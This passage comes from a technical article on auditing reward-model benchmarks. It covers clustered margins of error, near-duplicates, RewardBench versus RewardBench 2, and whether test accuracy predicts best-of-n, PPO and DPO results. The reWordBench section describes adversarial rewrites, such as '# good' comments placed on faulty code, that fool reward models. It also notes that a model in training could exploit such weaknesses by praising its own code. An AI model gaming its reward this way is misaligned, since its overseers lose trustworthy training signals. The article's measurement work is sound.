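| Wins in the cluster | Contribution if the ten are independent | Contribution as a cluster |
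|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 6.4 | 64 |

If the reward model loses all ten comparisons in a cluster, that cluster adds ten times as much to the clustered variance as ten separate losses would. A cluster with the average share of wins adds nothing, so a test set full of such clusters has a clustered standard error below the ordinary one, as can happen with RM-Bench's style pairings.

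For deduplicated accuracy, each deviation is measured from $A_{\text{dedup}}$ and multiplied by its weight $1/m_i$, and the number of clusters $K$ replaces $N$ in front of the square root. The weights and the standard error can use different clusters. For example, two comparisons that share a prompt but test different things each keep a full weight, but their deviations should be added together in the standard error.

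### Resampling by cluster

An auditor can also estimate the margin by simulation. A program randomly draws $K$ clusters with replacement from a file of $K$ clusters, so a cluster can appear more than once or not at all. It recalculates the score from all the comparisons in the drawn clusters, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. Drawing individual comparisons instead of clusters would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent.

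*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models respond to misleading context, is a good example to copy. It resamples its 489 clusters with replacement 10,000 times, drawing 489 each time. It uses the same draws for every model, so any two models are compared on the same questions.

Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula gives the answer directly. Resampling is more useful for a complicated score, such as RewardBench's weighted average of sections. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that resamples whole clusters.

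### When there are few clusters

The formula and the resampling both estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the file, so neither works well when there are only a few. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this failure on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and checked whether a 95% interval contained the language model's score on the whole pool. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the ordinary interval contained that score only 51% of the time. Resampling templates raised this to 85%.

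The results were worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Resampling projects gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time when the 40 tasks came from two projects, and never when all 40 came from one, because every resample was then identical.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, resampling didn't solve the problem of scarce data either. For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If a reward model gets 20 out of 20 comparisons right, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, while both of these methods put the lower limit at about 84%. However, the Wilson interval, which *Personalized RewardBench* uses, doesn't account for clusters.

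For clustered questions, they recommend a hierarchical Bayesian model, which gives each cluster its own accuracy. Let $\theta$ be the overall accuracy and $d$ a number that controls how similar the clusters are. Cluster $t$ has accuracy $\theta_t$, and the model assumes

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big).$$

The average of the $\theta_t$ is $\theta$, and the correlation between two outcomes in a cluster is $\rho = 1/(d+1)$. When $d$ is small, clusters therefore tend to be won or lost as a whole. To fit the model, a program draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from broad starting distributions and weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed wins in every cluster. It then resamples $\theta$ by those weights and takes the middle 95% of the resampled values.

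This was the only method in their clustered simulations that had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulated data came from the model this method assumes, which gave it some advantage, but it also did well when the team changed the distribution of true accuracies.

An auditor should be careful with the Bayesian model when accuracy depends on cluster size. Kahan and colleagues warn that a similar method in medicine, the mixed-effects model, can miss both the average over patients and the average over clusters. It weights each cluster by the precision of that cluster's estimate, which depends on $\rho$. In the earlier example with 98% accuracy on the copies, raw accuracy was 84.2% and deduplicated accuracy was 76.4%. With $\rho = 0.1$, this kind of weighting would give about 81%, which matches neither figure. The Bayesian model probably has the same problem, so it is safest when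 the two averages are close.

Qiu's remedy uses information from outside the test. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated $\rho$ from 15 other original questions and their variants, then multiplied the ordinary margin of error by the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, the resulting intervals contained the true score 93% of the time. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated $\rho$ from other AI systems' results on the same tasks, and three earlier systems worked nearly as well as ten.

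An auditor could similarly run several reward models on the test set and use their average $\rho$. Qiu warns that $\rho$ is specific to each model and test, so the average gives a typical margin that may not be right for the model under audit.

*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) recommends improved methods for clusters that are few or very unequal in size. One family of methods, the wild cluster bootstrap, typically keeps every cluster but randomly flips the signs of its deviations to estimate how large an effect chance could produce. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which had 22 clusters, this method raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The conclusion did not change, but a similar increase might have changed a conclusion based on a p-value of 0.02.

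### Two reward models and two winners

Suppose reward models A and B score the same 1,000 comparisons. Only A is right on 60 of them, which form six clusters of ten near-duplicates. Only B is right on another 30, all unique. The remaining 910 are also unique, and both models are right on 810 of them and wrong on 100.

| | A | B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison counts once | 87.0% | 84.0% | A by 3.0 points |
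| Each cluster counts once | 86.3% | 88.8% | B by 2.5 points |

Of the 946 clusters, B alone is right on 30 and A alone is right on six. A leads in the first row only because each of its six wins appears ten times.

To find the margin of error, the auditor records the difference between the two models on each comparison, which is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right and 0 where they agree. The average is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the 95% interval would run from 1.1 to 4.9 points, so A's lead would look secure.

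Miller's formula applies to these differences too. Each of A's 60 wins is 0.97 above the average, so the deviations in a cluster of ten total 9.7. Squaring that gives about 94, so the six clusters contribute 565 to the sum. B's 30 wins contribute 32, and the 910 agreements contribute less than 1. The square root of the total is 24.4, and dividing by 1,000 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The interval now runs from −1.8 to 7.8, which includes zero, so the data don't show which model is better on this average.

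Even this interval is unreliable, because six of the file's 946 clusters supply about 95% of the variance. If the builders had left out three of those six questions, the models would have tied. In a simulation that resamples clusters, A fails to lead about 11% of the time.

If each cluster counts once, the standard error of B's lead is 0.6 points and the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 3.8 points, so B's lead of 30 questions to six is unlikely to be due to chance. If the builders made the copies by rewording, B is the better reward model.

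The answer could be different if the copies came from real traffic. Suppose the same six questions are known to make up 6% of what users ask every month. Then A's success on them is a fixed advantage and only the other 940 questions are a random sample, so A's 3.0-point lead has a standard error of about 0.5. The clustered standard error of 2.4 would be too cautious here, because it allows for other questions having been the frequent ones. If the popular questions do change from month to month, 2.4 is the right figure and A's lead is unproven.

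Accounting for the six clusters leaves A's standard error at 1.1 points but nearly doubles B's, from 1.2 to 2.3. A wins most comparisons, so its results on those clusters are close to its average, while B loses every comparison in all six. The standard error of the difference between the two scores grows by a factor of 2.6. An auditor comparing two models therefore has to calculate the design effect from the differences between their results instead of reusing the one for either score.

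The design effect can be much smaller than this. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro into 14 subjects and finds a design effect of 1.19 for the difference between the third and fourth models. Allowing for clusters raises the number of questions needed to separate them from about 34,000 to about 41,000, both far more than the test contains.

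Ranking more than two models also makes it more likely that at least one difference will look real by chance. Chandrahas compared nine language models on MMLU, which makes 36 pairs. After a correction for 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were too small to tell apart from noise. The calculation used only published averages, and question-by-question results might have separated more of the models. It also treated the questions as independent, and accounting for clustering might have separated fewer.

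### What to report

A reader can check most of these choices if the auditor publishes each outcome with its cluster label. If that isn't possible, a few lines beside the score are enough to prevent the worst misreadings. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises people choosing a test to consider the diversity of its items, its statistical power and the risk that a system was trained on the test's contents or format. The table shows a sample report for the example above, with an invented clustering rule and overlap check.

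| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 |
| Distinct prompts, after merging rewordings | 946 |
| Clustering rule and threshold | Prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer each above 0.90 cosine similarity; all clusters read by hand |
| Raw accuracy, with clustered 95% interval | A: 87.0% ± 2.2; B: 84.0% ± 4.4 |
| Deduplicated accuracy, with 95% interval | A: 86.3% ± 2.2; B: 88.8% ± 2.0 |
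| Difference, with clustered 95% interval | By comparison, A ahead by 3.0 (−1.8 to 7.8); by cluster, B ahead by 2.5 (1.3 to 3.8) |
| Training-overlap check | Searched both models' preference data for shared seven-word sequences in prompts and answers; 12 prompts matched, no answers; base models' training data unavailable |

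## What a reported accuracy says about a reward model in use

Even a deduplicated accuracy with a correct margin of error describes performance on only one kind of comparison. In use, a reward model also receives other wordings, harder questions and answers from other language models. Researchers have tested the effect of each of these changes. Others have used reward models to select answers or train language models, then checked whether the reward models with higher test accuracy gave better results.

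### The same comparisons, reworded

*reWordBench*, the set of 28 rewrites of RewardBench, isolates the effect of wording because the questions and correct outcomes are meant to stay the same. Wu and colleagues ran it on ten leading models from December 2024. The table gives pairwise accuracy for the retrained versions of Skywork's first two reward models. Each rewrite applies to only part of RewardBench, so accuracy before rewriting differs from one rewrite to another.

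| Rewrite | 8B before | 8B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 82% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% | 87% | 83% | 66% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% | 83% | 68% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Formats of right and wrong mathematics answers swapped | 95% | 73% | 91% | 71% |
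| Comment "# bad" on each line of working code, "# good" on faulty code | 93% | 22% | 80% | 39% |
| Faulty code pasted after the end of working code, and vice versa | 93% | 15% | 80% | 49% |

Ordinary users would rarely write deliberately misleading examples like the last two. But a language model in training could find the same weakness by accident, for instance by adding comments that praise its own code.

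Near-duplicates can't explain these drops. The rewritten comparisons cover the same questions in the same proportions, so any repetition has the same weight before and after. A shared cue explains part of the drop in mathematics, where the right answers originally had their results in a box and the wrong ones didn't. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on average across the ten models. Mathematics makes up one ninth of RewardBench's headline score, so this drop lowers that score by only about 1.2 points.

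Memorised test items could be another cause, and Wu and colleagues suspect some overfitting. But when they trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA collection with little known overlap with RewardBench, the model's accuracy on chat comparisons still fell from 93.6% to an average of 78.3% across the rewrites. Another model's accuracy rose from 71% to 83% when the team added meaningless phrases such as "and true is true", which memorisation wouldn't explain. Much of the effect therefore looks like ordinary sensitivity to wording. It still matters for rankings, because the standard reward model that was most accurate of the seven on the original comparisons lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

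Training can reduce this sensitivity. If $s$ is the human rating of answer $y$, and $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of that answer, Wu and colleagues minimised the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The second term penalises the reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table compares the resulting model with one trained the standard way on the same data.

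| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, rewritten | With penalty, original | With penalty, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

A buyer with only the original scores would choose the standard model in every section. On the rewritten comparisons, the model with the penalty scores higher in every section except Safety, even though its extra training used only paraphrases and most of the rewrites are of other kinds.

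The reward model with the penalty also seemed to work better in use. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge usually preferred the picks of the one with the penalty, which won up to 59% of the time. Among answers of nearly equal length, it won 57% to 58% of the time. These samples had only 100 to 250 pairs, so the advantage is uncertain, and the judge was the language model that wrote the paraphrases for training.

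### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues report that leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The highest score in their 2025 results was 84.1%, for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Liu and colleagues reported 86.5% for the version with extra training data.

Repetition in RewardBench explains almost none of the fall. Every coding problem appears in six programming languages, so removing the copies leaves the accuracy on code unchanged. The reused chat questions could change a strong model's overall score by a few tenths of a point at most.

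The change of format explains much more. With three wrong answers instead of one, the accuracy of a model that scores at random falls from 50% to 25%, even though the model is no worse. For a better model, the effect depends on whether it tends to score several wrong answers above the correct one on the same prompt.

The first version of Skywork's smaller reward model scored 92.5% on RewardBench and averages 72.9% on the five sections of RewardBench 2 that use this four-answer format. If its results against the three wrong answers were independent, a pairwise accuracy of $p$ would give a four-answer accuracy of $p^3$. Solving for $p$ in each section gives an average of about 89%. But a model that loses to one wrong answer tends to lose to others on the same prompt, and the best result in Zhou and Li's four-answer tests was close to $p^2$. On that pattern, the Skywork model's pairwise accuracy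 would be about 85%. Under these two estimates, the format would account for roughly 12 to 16 points of the 20-point gap between the scores, leaving between three and eight for everything else. Anyone with the RewardBench 2 file can measure pairwise accuracy directly by splitting each prompt into three comparisons.

Item difficulty varies greatly by section. The same model scores 96.2% on Focus and 93.3% on Safety, but 69.9% on factual accuracy, 62.8% on mathematics and 42.5% on following precise instructions. Part of the difficulty comes from how the test builders produce the wrong answers. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with factual errors that language models made on their own than with errors they were told to make. Test sets with planted mistakes may therefore make reward models look better than they are.

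The effect of new prompts is the hardest to isolate. Familiarity with RewardBench probably did not cause most of the fall. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without tuning them to RewardBench, and the 14 sound ones in their training experiment still scored 15 to 27 points lower on RewardBench 2. However, scores on the two test sets agree less closely for other developers' models than for theirs. Malik and colleagues suggest that some developers may have fitted their models to the first RewardBench, so familiarity could still explain why some models' scores fell further than others.

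### Agreement between test sets

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open reward models with their averages on seven newer test sets. The overall correlation was positive, but models scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably do better on the newer sets than models scoring about 80%. The table shows some models from their main results, with averages over the six newer sets in those results: RewardBench 2, both parts of PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

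| Model | RewardBench | Average of six newer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge | 84.2% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4% | 63.5% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B, retrained | 93.1% | 65.1% |
| LDL-Reward, 27B | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1% | 70.2% |

RewardBench has some use for comparing similar models. Among the eight older open reward models in those results, its scores correlate at 0.90 with the newer averages. This relation doesn't hold when the comparison includes other kinds of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores lower on RewardBench than all eight, yet its newer average is higher than seven of theirs. One possible reason is that many open reward models share a base model or training data, so they may also share an advantage on RewardBench that doesn't carry over to the newer averages.

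Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement. Across 17 of their own reward models, the correlations between RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE were all between 0.89 and 0.98. But the team had deliberately made three of the 17 bad by training them on comparisons with flipped labels. Any reasonable test would rank those three at the bottom, and a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation by themselves. Without them, the correlation between RewardBench and accuracy on PPE's human votes falls from 0.94 to about 0.26. The correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 falls only from 0.97 to about 0.90.

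The lower correlations are more relevant to a buyer choosing among competent reward models. A high correlation across a very mixed group shows that both test sets can separate good models from broken ones, which is easier than comparing competent models.

### Selecting answers and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 answers to each question in seven benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The average quality of a reward model's selections correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. RewardBench 2's Factuality section was the most predictive.

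This is encouraging for anyone who uses a reward model to select answers, with two qualifications. The 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got most of the 16 answers right, so the reward model's choice made little difference.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows four of the reward models. The two result columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

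| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, strong | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, weaker | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| From Tulu 3 8B SFT, flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 17 and was the best at selecting answers, but PPO with it barely improved the language model. PPO with the Tulu-based model, which scored 23 points lower, produced a much better result.

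Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch. Reward models worked much better in PPO when they came from the same family as the language model being trained, and when they had been trained on similar prompts. Nine sound reward models met both conditions. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but their results after PPO all fell between 59.5 and 60.7, and the higher scorers had no clear advantage. The five mismatched models scored 65.6 or more on RewardBench 2, and their results after PPO ranged from 54.5 to 58.5. Across these 14 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and result after PPO is about −0.72.

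No correction for redundancy would fix this, because the score doesn't measure how well the reward model suits the language model being trained. The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Training on chosen and rejected answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, without reinforcement learning. It makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers can use a reward model to pick the pairs. In the PPE experiment, Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models scored them. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen answer, and the answer at a randomly drawn rank became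 the rejected one. The team trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The original language model was rated 1178, and the nine trained versions ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the highest and lowest versions means that people would prefer the highest about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the language model. One of the four was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard soon afterwards, and the version trained with it was rated 1173.

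Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the final ratings. Pairwise accuracy on PPE's own human votes was the best predictor, with a reported correlation of 0.77. PPE can also be used to get a reward model's ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the answers, but the agreement between this ranking and people's ranking predicted almost nothing about the final ratings. Among the questions with checkable answers, mathematics was the most useful subject for predicting those ratings.

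Predictions improved slightly, to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any area during training. An average over many easy comparisons can hide such a weakness, which is another reason to report results by section.

Nine models are too few to establish these figures firmly. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.77 from nine independent points has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also examined 12 measures across 12 domains, so the best measure would probably do less well if the experiment were repeated.

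A later study found a similar gap between accuracy and results. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make reward models less sensitive to style without retraining them. They found neurons (individual values inside the network) that tracked five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They held these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values while the model scored answers.

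They chose pairs for DPO using two small reward models, with and without corrections, and a 70-billion-parameter one. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that a language-model judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a score out of 10 from another judge.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
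|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 96.6 | 75.0 | 40.6 | 7.42 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 86.7 | 71.3 | 37.8 | 7.64 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 89.7 | 73.0 | 44.0 | 7.60 |
| GRM, 2B | 89.0 | 68.0 | 37.5 | 7.45 |
| GRM with neurons held fixed | 89.1 | 68.6 | 41.9 | 7.53 |

The 70B model scored highest on both reward-model test sets but often gave worse results than much smaller models with corrections. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that average accuracy was not correlated with alignment, meaning the quality of the trained language models' answers. The evidence is limited because it covers variants of only three reward models and relies on language-model judges, which have their own biases. When the team trained Gemma 2 9B instead, the 70B model produced the highest AlpacaEval win rate before adjustment for length.

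One of their results shows how an average can hide large changes. A correction that estimates and removes the effect of length raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 49.8% to 80.1%. It also lowered accuracy on the Easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%, so the overall score stayed at 71.3%.

Shinoda and colleagues drew 500 RewardBench comparisons at random to choose the neurons and tested on the rest. RewardBench has six versions of each coding problem, so a random draw of this size puts versions of about two thirds of the problems in both sets. The effect on the test score was probably small because the team tuned only a few settings, but splitting by problem would have avoided the overlap.

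### Labelling only the disagreements

When two good reward models agree on most comparisons, most labels reveal nothing about which is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore spend labels only where reward models disagree most. They start with a large pool of prompts and unlabelled answers and rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest in the pool is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B, with rescaled scores $s'_A$ and $s'_B$, they choose the prompt $q$ and the answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ that maximise

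$$\Big|\big[s'_A(q,a_1)-s'_A(q,a_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(q,a_1)-s'_B(q,a_2)\big]\Big|.$$

For example, A might give the two answers 0.9 and 0.3, and B might give them 0.4 and 0.7. A's score is 0.6 higher for the first answer and B's is 0.3 higher for the second, so the discrepancy is 0.9.

The team applied this rule to ten reward models, using 1,000 prompts with five answers each. They selected the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of reward models, which left 450 comparisons to label instead of the 10,000 needed to cover every pair of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer was better. A reward model won a comparison if it agreed with the judge and the other reward model didn't, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked the reward models by these wins. The table shows how often eight of the ten agreed with the judge, beside their scores on RewardBench 2.

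| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma 27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
| URM, Llama 8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM, Llama 8B | 66.5% | 48.3% |

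The RewardBench 2 leader came last of the ten models, behind even OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed test sets overestimate the leader's robustness. That would fit existing doubts about the Skywork-Reward-V2 scores, but the selection rule could also have affected the ranking.

Chance and the choice of judge are unlikely to explain this result. The ranking hardly changed over five runs with different prompts and answers, while rankings from randomly chosen comparisons varied much more. On a sample of 200 comparisons, Claude agreed with two other language models at least 95% of the time and with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

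The rescaling is a more serious concern. Suppose a reward model's scores run from −10 to 10, apart from a single score of 90. Rescaling then shrinks its ordinary gaps between answers to a fifth of what they would be without that score. As a result, the rule mostly picks comparisons on which the other reward model has an unusually wide gap, and reward models are presumably right more often when their gaps are wide. One outlier could therefore cause the first model to lose many comparisons. Ranking by the reward models' predicted probabilities, or rescaling by the typical gap instead of the extremes, would show how much this matters.

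There may also be fewer separate cases than labels. One answer with an extreme score can be compared with all nine other answers to the same prompt, so an auditor should count the distinct prompts among the 450 comparisons.

Agreement with the judge doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary requests either. The two reward models disagree in nearly every selected comparison, so one is right and the other wrong. As a result, the ten agreement rates average 50%, and would even if every model were 99% accurate on ordinary requests. The leader's 24.9% means that the judge usually agreed with the other model in the leader's most extreme disagreements, which could be very rare in use.

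Labelling a random sample of the pairs on which two models disagree would keep most of the saving in labels and estimate how the models compare in ordinary use. Suppose a buyer has 10,000 unlabelled pairs of answers from real use and two reward models, A and B, that disagree on 800 of them. The buyer labels a random 200 of those 800, and A is right on 120. A's estimated lead in accuracy is then 8% × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points if the comparisons are independent. Labelling random pairs from the whole pool would take about 2,600 labels to reach the same precision. This method estimates the difference in accuracy between the two models but not how accurate either one is, since both can be wrong where they agree.

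Extreme disagreements may also be useful for training. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, and its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8% to 59.9%. They report no control trained on 4,500 random comparisons, so some or all of the gain may come from training on more data.

### A 95% score, a one-point lead and a large drop

A buyer who sees 95% on RewardBench can at least conclude that the reward model isn't broken, because the three models that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels all scored below 70%. But the score doesn't guarantee good judgment on harder material. LDL-Reward scores 95.0% on RewardBench, but Liu and colleagues list it at 45.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

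A reward model with 95% pairwise accuracy may pick a good answer less than 95% of the time when it chooses among many. If only one of 16 answers is right, and the model has an independent 95% chance of scoring it above each of the others, it ranks the right answer first only 46% of the time. The figure would be higher if the model's errors tended to occur together or if several answers were right. A buyer who plans to use best-of-16 sampling should therefore test the model on picking the best of 16 answers.

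A one-point lead is rarely a good reason to choose one reward model over another. RewardBench has at most 2,140 distinct problems. If two models give different results on 6% of them and each problem counts once, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about one point, without allowing for shared cues or tuning on the test set. Even a real lead may not matter for training. In the PPO experiment, two suitable reward models were almost 19 points apart on RewardBench 2, and the lower-scoring one gave a slightly better result. Someone choosing a reward model for training would learn more from a short trial run with each candidate than from their scores.

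A large drop on a new test set may come from the format, so a buyer should first check what random guessing would score on each set, then compare the drop with those of similar models. InternLM2 20B fell 34 points, from 90.2% on RewardBench to 56.3% on RewardBench 2, while ArmoRM and OffsetBias started at about the same level and fell 24. The extra ten points need an explanation specific to InternLM2, such as a shared cue, overlap with its training data or a weakness in one subject. They don't prove that its first score was inflated, since it scores higher than both other models on RM-Bench. Checking its results by section, then testing it on new comparisons in the weakest sections, would help to separate these explanations.
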